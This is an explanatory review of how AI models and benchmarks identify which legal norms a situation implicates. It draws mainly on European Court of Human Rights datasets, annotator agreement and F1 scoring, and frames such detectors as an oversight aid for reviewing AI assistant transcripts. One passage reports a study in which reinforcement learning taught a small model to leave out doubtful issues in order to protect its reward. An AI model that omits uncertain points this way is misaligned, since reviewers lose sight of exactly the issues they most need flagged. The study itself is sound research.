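# How reliably AI models identify which norms a situation implicates

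## What it means for a situation to implicate a norm

Norm identification means working out which norms bear on a described situation. A norm here is any written rule, right, statute or principle that sets out how someone should act or be treated. Lawyers identify norms when they listen to a client's story and decide which laws to look up. Language models can do it too, and a detector is any model, or prompt to a model, that takes in a situation and outputs the norms at issue. Most of what researchers know about detectors comes from law, above all from cases at the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR), which rules on alleged breaches of the European Convention on Human Rights. Detectors could also help people supervise AI assistants.

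### Relevance, application and violation

Suppose a block of flats has a rule that residents must not make noise their neighbours can hear between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., except for emergency repairs. At 11 p.m., a resident drills into her bathroom wall.

Suppose a resident is working on a wall after ten at night. The building manager will think at once of the quiet-hours rule, but not of the rule about bicycles in the hallway. In the usual legal phrase, the situation implicates the quiet-hours rule, which means only that somebody has to consider it. Whether the rule applies depends on its conditions and exceptions. If she is opening the wall to reach a burst pipe, the exception covers her. If she is hanging a mirror, the rule applies, and the manager then has to find out whether the neighbours could hear her. If the walls were too thick for that, she didn't break the rule.

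The rule is relevant in all of these versions, including the burst pipe, because the manager still had to read the exception and decide that it applied. A detector that named the rule only when it predicted a breach would have left it out, and nobody would have asked whether a dripping tap counts as an emergency.

The distinction between relevance and application is not sharp, though. If the resident had drilled at three in the afternoon, most managers would call the quiet-hours rule irrelevant, but only because they had already checked one of its conditions without noticing. If the resident had drilled at two minutes to ten, managers might disagree about whether the rule was relevant.

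### What a list of norms is good for

AI assistants increasingly work under written principles, such as the constitutions and model specifications that their developers publish. A person reviewing transcripts of an assistant's work can't keep every principle in mind for each one. If the assistant booked a trip with a customer's saved card, a detector might name the principles on privacy and on spending without permission. The reviewer then has two principles to check, and she can still judge whether they apply and whether the assistant broke them. An oversight signal is an output that people use in this way to decide what to review, stop or trust in an AI system.

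The list can include an irrelevant norm (a false alarm) or omit a relevant one (a miss). A false alarm takes a few minutes of the reviewer's time, though many of them may make her lose patience with the tool. A miss is worse if she works from the list, because then nobody checks the omitted norm and nothing on the list shows that it is missing.

There is some evidence from law on what happens to an unnamed issue. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) turned 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments into trees. The root of each tree is the claim, for example that an insurer must pay out on a death. Below it are the issues on which the claim depends, such as whether the death was an insured accident, and below those are sub-issues, such as whether the accident was sudden, fortuitous and external. A model receives the facts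 and the claim, reasons in writing, and predicts the court's order. A second model then marks, for each issue in the tree, whether the reasoning mentioned it (coverage) and whether the reasoning reached the court's conclusion on it (correctness).

Models got an issue right much less often when they mentioned none of its sub-issues than when they reached correct conclusions on the sub-issues they mentioned. One small model, EXAONE-3.5-7.8B, never listed the three conditions of an insured accident and instead produced irrelevant analysis. Because this comparison is between different cases, part of the gap may come from hard cases causing both omissions and errors. The comparison also covers only models that both name the issues and reason about them, whereas a human reviewer might notice a missing issue unaided.

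Lee and colleagues also ran a training experiment that matters more for oversight. They trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, by reinforcement learning, with its score on these trees as the reward. A correct final order earned 5 points. In a tree with $N$ issues below the root, each issue mentioned earned $2/N$ points, and each issue both mentioned and correctly resolved earned a further $3/N$. Training raised correctness but lowered coverage, even though the reward gave points for every issue mentioned. They attribute this to the model learning to avoid doubtful issues, because a wrong conclusion on a sub-issue does more damage further up the tree than leaving it out. Giving the untrained model retrieved statutes and precedents instead improved both coverage and correctness, by about 0.4 points out of 10 overall.

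Results from one small model and one reward scheme don't establish a general rule. But they give reason to question whether training a model to be right is enough alone to produce a good detector, since reviewers most need to hear about the doubtful norms.

### Why the evidence comes from law

Lawyers treat identifying the relevant norm as a separate skill. American law schools teach a four-step routine, Issue, Rule, Application, Conclusion (IRAC), and the first step is called issue spotting. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 162 tests of legal reasoning, illustrates the routine with a company that is sued in federal court. The company makes most of its sales in Texas, has its headquarters in California and runs a factory in Florida.

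- **Issue:** where is the company's principal place of business?
- **Rule:** under a Supreme Court decision, *Hertz Corp. v. Friend*, it is the place from which the senior officers direct the company.
- **Application:** the chief executive and the board work in California.
- **Conclusion:** California.

A norm detector covers the issue and rule steps in one go, since it has to get from the facts to a named provision.

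LegalBench tests the steps separately, and a model that succeeds at one may still fail at another. In an issue-spotting task, the model reads a post from a public legal advice forum, such as one from someone whose social services office has demanded a year of bank records, and answers whether it raises a question of welfare law. In a conclusion task, the prompt states that the Uniform Commercial Code governs sales of goods while the common law governs services and real estate, and the model answers which one covers Alice's sale of her bike to Bob. A model could answer every question of this second kind correctly but never identify the Uniform Commercial Code as relevant when the prompt doesn't mention it.

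IRAC has since spread through legal AI, in both benchmarks and prompts, according to *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026). Less work has been done on the issue step alone. In *LexIssue*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that a court can't meaningfully apply rules until it knows what the parties dispute. They had legal experts write out the disputed issues in 430 Chinese civil cases, about three per case, and asked eight models to find them from the two sides' claims and defences. The best unaided model, Gemini-3-Flash, scored 0.70 out of 1, though the eight did not include the strongest systems of late 2026. Models also had trouble getting from relevance to application. Even when they found the right dispute, they often could not identify its role in the case, such as whether it concerned an element of the claim or a defence against it.

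The other reason is practical. Courts publish the facts of each case and the provisions they considered, so researchers can download thousands of situations already labeled with norms. The litigants and judges who identified those norms had strong reasons to be careful.

### From application to judgment in Strasbourg

A person who believes that a state has infringed her Convention rights must normally go through the national courts first. She then has four months to post an application form to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. According to the Court's *Notes for filling in the application form* (2026), she must set out the facts in chronological order in section E. In section F, she must name the Article of the Convention that she relies on for each complaint and briefly explain how the state infringed it. The example in the Notes cites Article 6 § 1 for a compensation claim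 that took the national courts from January 2002 to April 2012. Every applicant therefore has to identify which norms her own situation implicates. Some evidently use AI to do this, because the Notes now advise anyone who uses AI tools to check that the legal arguments they produce are accurate, relevant and complete.

According to the European Court of Human Rights' leaflet *Your application to the ECHR*, what happens next depends on the case. A single judge rejects applications that clearly fail the admissibility criteria, such as the deadline. A Committee of three judges takes repetitive cases, and a Chamber of seven takes the rest. Before examining the merits, the Chamber sends the application to the government for its observations and gives the applicant a chance to reply. If it finds the case admissible, it decides whether the state violated the Convention. Either side can then ask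 the Grand Chamber of 17 judges to rehear the case, which it does only in exceptional cases.

In the European Court of Human Rights' *Radomilja and Others v. Croatia [GC]*, the Grand Chamber held that the court may examine a complaint under provisions the applicant never cited, as long as it stays within the facts she complained of. Strasbourg Observers (2023), a blog about the court, describes a case in which an applicant named Grosam relied on Article 2 of Protocol 7, which grants a right of appeal in criminal matters. He argued that this Article applied because the disciplinary proceedings in his case should count as criminal and the exception for cases heard by the highest tribunal did not cover him. The Chamber avoided these arguments by treating the complaint as mainly about Article 6, the right to a fair trial.

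This procedure gives rise to two prediction tasks. In the older one, violation prediction, a model predicts which Articles the court found violated. *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2021) introduced allegation prediction, in which a model predicts which Articles the applicant says the state violated, along with a dataset of about 11,000 cases. *LexGLUE* (Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues, 2021), a set of legal language benchmarks, includes both, with violation prediction as Task A and allegation prediction as Task B. In both tasks, the model is given the numbered paragraphs of facts from the judgment. The benchmark limits the possible answers to 10 of the Convention's 66 Articles, leaving out those that cannot be violated, rarely come up, or concern procedure.

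Both tasks are multi-label classification, in which each item may have several correct labels or none. With ten Articles, the model in effect answers ten yes-or-no questions about each case. In the original allegation data, which tracked 40 Articles, training cases had an average of 1.8 alleged Articles.

Task B comes closest in this literature to testing relevance. Task A combines relevance, application and violation. If Article 3, the prohibition of torture, is missing from a case's Task A labels, nobody may have raised ill-treatment, or the court may have examined the allegation at length and rejected it. A reviewer would want Article 3 on her list only in the second case. Task A is also harder because a ruling depends heavily on precedent, whereas Chalkidis and colleagues say that one can usually predict the allegations from the facts alone.

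The archive is a skewed sample of situations, which matters for both tasks. In 2025 the court decided 38,573 applications, but only 7,011 ended in a judgment, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Analysis of statistics 2025* (2026). The judges joined many of those applications together, so the year produced 914 judgments. The proportion of applications ending in a judgment was lower still from January to October 2026, at 3,687 of 26,894, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Statistics* (2026). The benchmark's cases date from 2001 to 2019, but the sifting was at least as severe then. In 2016, 1,927 applications ended in a judgment and 36,580 were rejected or removed from the list. Of the 914 judgments in 2025, 816 found at least one violation, according to the Council of Europe's *The European Court of Human Rights publishes its annual report* (2026). A detector trained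 on judgments therefore learns mostly from situations in which something went wrong, and from few in which there was little to check.

In one case from the allegation data, Tajikistan wanted a man, K.I., on charges of belonging to an extremist movement. Russian police arrested him in Moscow in November 2013, and the courts repeatedly extended his detention while he argued that he risked ill-treatment if Russia sent him back. His application alleged violations of Article 3 and of Article 5, the right to liberty and security. The model that Chalkidis and colleagues trained predicted only Article 3, although four paragraphs of the facts clearly pointed to Article 5.

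A reviewer with that output would have been right to look into ill-treatment but wrong to conclude that the detention needed no attention. To rely on a norm that a detector names, she needs to know how often the norms it names turn out to be relevant, and to rely on a norm's absence, she needs to know how often the detector leaves out relevant norms, and which ones.

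## Deciding what counts as the right answer

To count a detector's misses and false alarms, researchers need an answer key that lists the norms each situation actually implicates. The model that overlooked K.I.'s detention was marked as missing a norm because his application had cited Article 5. If his lawyer had forgotten to cite that Article, the same output would have counted as perfect. Researchers have based their answer keys on what applicants alleged, what courts cited and what legal experts annotated afterwards. All three sources omit some relevant norms and include some irrelevant ones.

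### Allegations, citations and expert markup

Applicants can easily allege a violation of an extra Article, and the allegation may succeed, so some allegations will have little to do with the facts. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, gave two specialists in Convention law the facts of 40 cases and asked them to mark the passages that bore on each of 76 allegations. One specialist found nothing to mark for six of the allegations, and the other found nothing for three of the same six. So perhaps 4 to 8% of the allegations in that sample had no basis in the facts, unless the published text left out the relevant ones.

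Applicants also overlook Articles that apply to their cases. Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, used the 9,000 training cases in LexGLUE to count how often the court found a violation of an Article that the applicant had not alleged. This happened most often with the protection of property, in 0.77% of cases, and the figures for all ten Articles add up to about 3%. The true number of overlooked Articles is probably higher, because this count leaves out any that nobody raised and any that the court raised but found the state had not violated.

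Violation findings make a much worse answer key for relevance. In LexGLUE, the court found a violation of Article 14 in only 31% of the cases in which applicants alleged discrimination under it. A key made from violations would therefore omit Article 14 from the other 69%, but would omit the protection of property from only 13% of the cases in which applicants alleged a breach of it. A detector trained on this key would learn to flag discrimination only rarely.

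In countries that publish judgments but not allegations, researchers usually rely on the citations in the judgments. For *LeSICiN*, Paul, Goyal and Ghosh (2021) collected the facts of 66,090 Indian criminal cases and treated every section of the Indian Penal Code cited in the judgment as a correct answer. They kept only the 100 most cited of more than 500 sections, so rarely cited offences never count as correct answers.

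Judges sometimes cite provisions for reasons unrelated to the facts. *Learning Fine-grained Fact-Article Correspondence in Legal Cases* (Ge, Huang and colleagues, 2021) examined Chinese criminal judgments and found that they cited, on average, more than one article per case that matched none of the extracted facts. Often the judge had cited the article to support a point of evidence or in connection with a part of the judgment that the researchers had not extracted. The judgments also left out many relevant provisions, mostly judicial interpretations (documents that supplement the statutes), which judges tend to skip when they don't affect the decision.

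A court may also apply a rule without naming it. Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026), in *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, searched French civil judgments for passages that apply an article of the Civil Code that the judgment never cites. OpenAI's model o3 selected candidate passages, and legal experts reviewed 1,015 of them and confirmed 450. If the answer key were based on citations alone, a model that named the article in any of those 450 passages would be scored as wrong.

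Experts could in principle fix these problems by listing the relevant norms themselves, but researchers have mostly asked them to find passages for norms that somebody else had already named. In *PROSLEX* (Adhikary, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), pairs of legal experts marked up 1,623 Indian Supreme Court cases for seven sections of the Penal Code. They used only cases in which the court had upheld the section, so a case in which the court rejected a rioting charge was not included as an example of rioting law being relevant.

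Ge and colleagues came closer to an independent answer key. They pooled every article of law cited in about 600 judgments for the same crime, and had annotators trained in criminal law match each fact in each case against the whole pool. This produced about 16 relevant articles per case for one of the two crimes they studied and about 8 for the other.

### Errors in the records

The Strasbourg data are incomplete even as a record of what applicants alleged. Researchers take the allegations from HUDOC, the court's public case database. While trying out the marking task, Xu and colleagues' specialists noticed that some allegations were missing. The team then compared the database with the judgments for all 50 cases in its sample, including ten pilot cases, and found mismatches in about 25%. The specialists believe HUDOC records the main allegation and leaves out subsidiary ones.

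Correctly naming a subsidiary Article therefore counts as a false alarm, and a model trained on these records learns to leave such Articles out. Some of the "unalleged" violations in LexGLUE may also have been alleged but not recorded in HUDOC. But the 25% figure may not hold for all of LexGLUE, because Xu and colleagues drew their cases from 2019 to 2022, mostly later than LexGLUE's, and chose them so that each of ten Articles came up at least five times.

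The most striking errors are in labels for whether a norm was violated, not whether it was relevant. The test set of a dataset released by Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras in 2019 had 1,024 cases labeled as non-violations. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) found that only 382 of these labels were correct. In 636 of the other cases, the court had declared the application wholly or partly inadmissible. The remaining six were presumably what Namazov et al. call implicit violations, where the court's conclusion shows a violation, for instance by awarding damages, but lacks the keywords that Chalkidis et al. had searched for.

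An inadmissible case can still implicate a norm. For example, if a prisoner complains of beatings but misses the deadline, Article 3 is still relevant. The 2021 dataset that introduced allegation prediction did much better on the same check: 132 of the 135 non-violations in its test set were correct.

The input is a problem as well as the labels, because the court's staff draft the facts section during the proceedings and finalise it only after the judges have decided, according to Santosh and colleagues. Xu and colleagues warned their annotators that the staff had already trimmed the facts, after an exchange between the applicant and the government, and that the text no longer represented the original complaint. If the court stopped pursuing a complaint, the facts behind it may have been cut to a sentence. Santosh and colleagues also cite Medvedeva and colleagues, who found it harder to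 predict outcomes from texts written before the decision. An AI assistant's transcript will not have been edited in this way before a detector reads it.

### How far two specialists agreed

Xu and colleagues built a dataset, RAVE, to find out how much specialists differ. The two specialists were a former case lawyer at the court and a visiting law professor who had been a trainee there. For each Article allegedly violated, they predicted whether the court would find a violation and highlighted the words in the facts that supported their prediction. The texts averaged 2,764 words, of which one specialist highlighted 485 on average and the other 373.

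Two people who leave most of a text blank will agree about most of its words whatever they highlight. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of words on which the experts agree, either because both highlighted the word or because neither did. $p_e$ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each had highlighted as many words as they actually did, but at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

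The mean kappa over the 76 pairs of case and Article was 0.24. Values ranged from −0.03 to 0.56, and only 13 were above 0.4. With the average word counts in RAVE, $p_e$ is about 0.74, so the mean kappa corresponds to a $p_o$ of about 0.80. In a typical case, the experts would have highlighted roughly 150 words in common, compared with about 65 by chance. These estimates are approximate because Xu and colleagues didn't count very common words such as "the" as highlighted.

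That is weak agreement between two well-qualified people, and models matched either of them even less well. But the experts already had the list of Articles at issue, so they disagreed only about which passages mattered. They came closest to judging relevance when they decided whether there was anything to highlight, and they agreed on 73 of the 76 pairs, a kappa of about 0.65. This figure depends on a handful of blank pairs, and knowing that the applicant had alleged an Article probably encouraged both experts to find something. Still, it suggests that two lawyers can agree that a case raises the right to private life while highlighting different passages.

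Experts can also agree more closely on passages than they did in RAVE. In PROSLEX, the two experts' passages had a mean overlap of 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, this measure does not correct for chance agreement, and a senior expert still had to settle about 37% of the annotations.

### Why they disagreed

Xu and colleagues trace disagreement among annotators either to the data or to the annotators themselves. The law may allow several interpretations, the court's staff may have written up the facts unclearly, or the annotators may not know enough about the allegation. Annotators may also be careless, struggle with the software or be influenced by their own opinions and training. Their habits and the case law may change over time.

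Few of these causes can be measured directly, so the team chose seven features as stand-ins. For six of them, it compared the mean kappa of pairs with the feature to that of pairs without it.

| Suspected cause | Stand-in | Mean kappa without | Mean kappa with | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal uncertainty | The judges split their vote | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.002 |
| Legal uncertainty | The court listed it as a key case | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
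| Missing details of the allegation | HUDOC omitted the allegation | 0.28 | 0.09 | <0.001 |
| Missing details of the allegation | The allegation concerned Article 6 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Personal judgment | The experts predicted different outcomes | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Personal judgment | The experts differed in familiarity with the case | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.65 |

The seventh stand-in was the number of paragraphs, for unclear writing. Agreement fell as the facts got longer, with a correlation of −0.27.

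The clearest result is that experts agree least about the evidence for allegations that HUDOC had omitted. The experts had the corrected list, but it did not show which allegations were the main ones. They also wanted to know which part of Article 6 the applicant had relied on, since a complaint about a slow trial and a complaint about a biased judge depend on different facts. A benchmark built from HUDOC's records probably leaves out some of the hardest norms, which would inflate the score of any detector tested on it.

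The other results are less solid. If the usual threshold of 0.05 is divided by the number of tests, seven, only omitted allegations and split votes remain significant. The result for split votes is also the opposite of what one would expect, since the experts agreed more when the judges had disagreed. Xu and colleagues suggest that the law may have settled in the meantime, but the cases dated from 2019 to 2022 and the paper came out in 2023, which leaves little time for that. Perhaps everyone in those cases knew which facts mattered and disagreed about their weight. The result for predicted outcomes is hard to interpret because the paper describes the coding in two opposite ways. If 1 stands for matching predictions, the experts agreed more when they expected the same result.

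### Agreement on the norm itself

For an answer key, it matters more whether experts agree on which norms are relevant. According to *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), many studies in legal language processing use a single annotator or don't report how often annotators agreed. A few studies have measured something close to expert agreement on which norms are relevant.

*STARD* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2024) collected legal questions from members of the public and had two annotators from law schools look for the relevant provisions among 55,348 articles of Chinese law. The annotators' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.53. It isn't clear which questions the kappa covers, because Su and colleagues say they dropped every question on which the annotators differed, yet they report 1,543 questions both for the kappa and for the final dataset.

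Ge and colleagues report that annotators agreed on 97.5% of fact-article pairs. Only about 6% of the pairs were relevant, so two annotators marking pairs relevant at random at that rate would agree on 89%. Corrected for chance, agreement is still good, with a kappa of roughly 0.78. However, some of the agreement came from the annotation software, which made annotators select certain articles together and stopped them from combining others.

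At the low end, Floro and colleagues' two main annotators agreed on 66.6% of the French pairs. One said yes to 50% of them and the other to 67%, so expected chance agreement ($p_e$) is 0.50 and kappa is 0.33. These pairs were hard by design, since o3 had already judged them all to be applications of the article. The same annotators also labelled 100 pairs that o3 had rejected, and agreed on 98. Kappa for those 100 is zero because one annotator said no to all of them, and expected chance agreement is then also 98%. Kappas are hard to compare between samples with such different mixes of easy and hard pairs.

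Floro and colleagues also asked whether a court had applied an article in its reasoning, which is a narrower question than whether the facts made the article relevant. None of these studies ran the obvious test for Strasbourg cases, which is to give two specialists the facts without the allegations and compare the Articles they list.

### Noise or real uncertainty

If disagreement is noise, better instructions should reduce it, and sometimes they do. In *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023), four annotators classified the style of reasoning in paragraphs from US Supreme Court opinions. They agreed more after the team introduced a chart that broke the decision into guided questions. Some of the French disagreement looks fixable the same way. In 256 of the 339 disputes, the more generous annotator said yes and the stricter one said no, as expected if they were using different thresholds.

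Other disputes seem to be about the law. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that legal concepts have a core of settled meaning and a penumbra where their application is uncertain, and Floro and colleagues suspect that some of their cases fall in the penumbra. One of these involved Article 1219, which lets a party to a contract withhold performance if the other side's failure is serious enough. The court wrote that a total refusal to perform was not justified because nobody had shown that a company was permanently without electricity. One main annotator didn't count this as applying the article, but the other and the adjudicator thought the court was applying the test of seriousness. A chart could get all three to agree without making their answer right.

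Floro and colleagues also found that models make mistakes more often where experts disagree. Their best combination of models produced 66 false alarms, 45 of them (68%) on disputed pairs. That share is high partly because disputed pairs made up 56% of all the pairs on which a false alarm was possible. The false alarm rate was 14.3% on disputed pairs and 8.4% on the rest. Floro and colleagues accept that unclear passages, rather than uncertainty in the law, may have confused both the lawyers and the models.

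When experts dispute whether a norm applies, that is often a reason to include it in a list of relevant norms. In another French case, a court dealing with consumer credit used a phrase about partial written evidence that comes from Article 1361 of the Civil Code. One annotator said that the court had applied the article. The other said that it had not, because the Consumer Code has its own rules of proof, and the adjudicator agreed. Even if they were right that Article 1361 did not apply, it was still relevant, because somebody had to work out which code governed the loan, just as the building manager had to read the exception for emergency repairs.

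Common ways of cleaning up labels discard this information. Su and colleagues removed disputed questions, so their test contains no close calls of that kind. Floro and colleagues' adjudicator resolved 314 of the 339 disputes as "no", although they kept a record of which pairs the annotators had disputed. By contrast, *Validate Your Authority* (2026), a benchmark on how later judgments treat earlier ones, gives a model a point for either "criticized" or "questioned" where experts accepted both descriptions.

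That works when a model has to give one answer. But a detector that outputs a list should have to name every norm the experts agree on, and should lose no points for naming one they dispute. A norm that one annotator marked carelessly would then enter the answer key as disputed, so each annotator should have to give a reason for any norm the other left out.

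## Scoring the predictions and reading the results

Once researchers have an answer key, they can sort a detector's decisions into hits (relevant norms it named), misses, false alarms and correct omissions (irrelevant norms it left off the list).

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, but it means little when most norms are irrelevant to most cases. In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025) count an average of 1.44 alleged Articles per case in LexGLUE's 1,000 test cases. With ten Articles to choose from, a detector that never named any would be right in about 86% of its 10,000 decisions. Researchers therefore use scores that don't count correct omissions.

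### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of the named norms that are relevant. Recall is the share of the relevant norms that the detector named. F1 combines the two. With $H$ hits, $M$ misses and $A$ false alarms:

$$P = \frac{H}{H+A} \qquad R = \frac{H}{H+M} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2H}{2H+A+M}$$

In K.I.'s case against Russia, the model named Article 3 but missed Article 5. With one hit, one miss and no false alarms, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67.

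F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A detector that listed all ten Articles for every case would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.14. An ordinary average would overrate it at 0.57, but its F1 would be only 0.25.

F1 also gives misses and false alarms equal weight, so two lists with the same score can be very different to work from. If another detector had listed Articles 3, 5, 6 and 8 for K.I., its precision would be 0.5 and its recall 1, for the same F1 of 0.67. A reviewer with that list would waste some time on fair trials and private life, but she would look into the detention, which she would not do with the model's actual output.

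Anyone who minds misses more than false alarms can use a weighted version:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

Setting $\beta$ to 2 treats recall as twice as important as precision. The model's output for K.I. then scores 0.56 and the longer list scores 0.83. But most studies of norm identification report only F1, and readers can't tell from F1 alone whether a detector identifies too many norms or too few.

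### Averages over norms and cases

To score a detector on many norms at once, researchers have to average. Micro-F1 pools the hits, misses and false alarms for all norms and computes a single F1 from the totals. Macro-F1 computes F1 for each norm separately and takes the mean. The two can differ widely when some norms are rare, as in this invented example:

| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | F1 |
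|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common norm | 810 | 90 | 90 | 0.90 |
| Rare norm | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Pooled (micro-F1) | 810 | 100 | 90 | 0.90 |
| Mean of the two norms (macro-F1) | | | | 0.45 |

The detector missed all ten instances of the rare norm. Micro-F1 barely changes because there are 810 hits, and it equals the score for the common norm alone to two decimal places, while macro-F1 is half as high.

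Macro-F1 has the opposite weakness, because a handful of cases can change it substantially. If the detector had found the rare norm in five of the ten cases, its F1 for that norm would be 0.67 and macro-F1 would rise from 0.45 to 0.78, while micro-F1 would still round to 0.90. It is safest to publish a score for every norm, along with the number of cases used to calculate it.

Researchers can also score each case separately and average the scores, which is closer to how a reviewer works. Pawar and colleagues use Jaccard similarity, the number of norms on both the detector's list and the answer key divided by the number on at least one of them. K.I.'s case scores 0.5 because one Article is on both lists and two are on at least one.

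### The first Strasbourg scores

The first scores for allegation prediction date from March 2021 and are now mainly of historical interest. Chalkidis and colleagues got their best test score with a model that processed each paragraph of the facts using a small version of BERT, an early language model, and then gave a probability for each of 40 Articles. They trained it on 9,000 of their 11,000 cases and tested it on the 1,000 most recent. Its micro-F1 was 73.7 out of 100, compared with 30.8 for random guessing.

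They broke the results down by Article only for their development data, another 1,000 cases that they used for tuning. Micro-F1 there was 72.7.

| Article | Training cases | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, prohibition of torture | 1,740 | 85.9 |
| 5, liberty and security | 1,623 | 81.1 |
| 6, fair trial | 5,437 | 80.1 |
| 2, right to life | 623 | 78.3 |
| Protocol 1, Article 1, protection of property | 1,558 | 77.9 |
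| 10, freedom of expression | 441 | 77.4 |
| 8, private and family life | 1,056 | 72.5 |
| 11, freedom of assembly | 162 | 72.1 |
| 14, prohibition of discrimination | 444 | 44.8 |
| 13, effective remedy | 1,665 | 29.2 |
| 34, individual applications | 547 | 10.0 |
| 46, binding force of judgments | 187 | 2.6 |

The other 28 Articles had fewer than 100 training cases each, and the model scored below 50 on them. Macro-F1 over all 40 Articles must therefore have been below 53, about 20 points lower than micro-F1.

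A shortage of examples explains only part of this. The model had ten times as many training cases for the right to an effective remedy as for freedom of assembly, but scored less than half as well on it. The legal expert who worked with Chalkidis and colleagues said the scores on Articles 2, 3, 5 and 6 were high because there were enough cases and because these Articles depend more on the facts than Articles such as 10 and 11 do. He said Articles 13, 14, 34 and 46 come up in a variety of ways, many of which depend on procedural technicalities.

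The expert's point about facts fits the scores at the bottom of the table better than those in the middle. He thought freedom of expression depended less on facts than the right to life did, and the model had fewer training cases for it, but the two scores are within a point of each other. Articles 13, 34 and 46 differ from these rights because they concern whether the applicant had a remedy at home, whether the state obstructed her application to Strasbourg, and whether it obeyed the court's judgments. Almost any applicant could also complain that national remedies were ineffective, so whether Article 13 appears in the answer key may depend as much on her lawyer's habits as on what happened to her.

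Chalkidis and colleagues also tested a human expert, who read the facts of 50 cases and chose which of Articles 2, 3, 5 and 6 the applicants should have relied on. His micro-F1 was 92.3, and their best model scored 87.6 on the same cases. The model scored slightly higher than he did on Article 5 (88.0 to 85.7) and much lower on Article 6 (84.2 to 95.0).

The expert lost some points by naming Article 3 or 5 when the applicant had not. He explained that lawyers often advise clients to drop claims they can't prove, such as a claim of torture with no documents to support it. If a norm is relevant whenever somebody has to consider it, the expert was right to name Article 3 in such a case and the answer key was wrong. So even a perfect detector of relevance would probably score below 100 on this test. However, the comparison covers only one expert and four of the easier Articles, so it can't show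 whether a specialist would have predicted Article 13 any better than the model did.

### Trained classifiers and prompted models

LexGLUE's shorter list of ten Articles leaves out 13, 34 and 46. The average number of alleged Articles per training case fell from 1.8 to 1.46, so about a fifth of the allegations dropped out of the answer key. On this easier list, LegalBERT, a BERT model pretrained on legal texts, reached a micro-F1 of 80.4 and a macro-F1 of 74.7 after further training on labeled examples (fine-tuning). Some of the improvement over 2021 comes from the shorter list.

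Chalkidis (2023), in *ChatGPT may Pass the Bar Exam soon, but has a Long Way*, ran the same test on GPT-3.5, the first model behind ChatGPT. The prompt contained the facts and the ten Articles to choose from, with no solved examples. GPT-3.5 scored 62.8 micro-F1 and 55.3 macro-F1. Guessing based on each Article's frequency in the training data would have scored 32.9 and 18.9. Better wording of the question raised GPT-3.5's scores to 64.0 and 58.2, but adding titles such as "Right to life" to the Article numbers did not raise them further. The model could take in only about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), so Chalkidis had to shorten many of the longer documents in the benchmark.

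Both models did worse on the harder task of predicting violations, where GPT-3.5 had a micro-F1 of 55.3 and LegalBERT 70.0.

Pawar and colleagues published precision and recall as well as F1, which makes their results more useful for judging a detector. They trained a model called AoS on the Strasbourg data. For each Article, AoS compares the Article's text with every sentence of the case, gives more weight to the sentences that match, and predicts whether the Article is relevant. Their baseline was a logistic regression, a much simpler model that uses only which words occur in the case. They trained one version of it normally and another with extra weight on rare Articles.

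They also prompted GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They gave it the text of one Article at a time with a case summary of at most 25 sentences, and asked whether the Article was applicable. To save money, they asked only about the three Articles that AoS ranked most likely in each case. The last two columns of this table are estimates for the whole test set, calculated from precision, recall and the average of 1.44 relevant Articles per case.

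| Model | Precision | Recall | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 580 | 190 |
| Logistic regression, reweighted | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 290 | 550 |
| AoS | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 240 | 460 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 160 | 1,420 |

Reweighting the logistic regression halved its misses and nearly tripled its false alarms, but micro-F1 rose by only four points. Anyone who deploys a detector can trade misses for false alarms, often by adjusting a single setting, and F1 gives little help in deciding how many false alarms to accept.

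GPT-4o mini has the lowest micro-F1 in the table and also the fewest misses. It avoided about 80 of the misses that AoS made, but raised roughly a dozen extra false alarms for each miss avoided. A reviewer of low-stakes cases would reject that trade-off, but someone looking for serious breaches might accept it.

However, GPT-4o mini's recall probably came mostly from AoS's shortlist, which it nearly reproduced by answering yes to about 2,700 of the 3,000 questions. The prompt encouraged yes answers by calling an Article applicable if anything in the case was similar or relevant to anything in the Article. With the same prompt, the open model Mistral-7B answered yes about 62% of the time and missed many more Articles.

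The logistic regression also did surprisingly well. After reweighting, it came within about four points of AoS on micro-F1 and scored well above GPT-3.5, even though it ignores word order. Much of this task evidently depends on vocabulary. Scores are only roughly comparable across studies, because some case descriptions name the Articles at issue, and Pawar and colleagues hid all numbers from AoS and the prompted models so that the descriptions would not reveal the answer.

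These results don't establish how well prompted models can do at best. Pawar and colleagues chose small models because of their budget and hardware, and expected larger ones to do better. Models have also improved a great deal since then.

### A hundred sections, or seven

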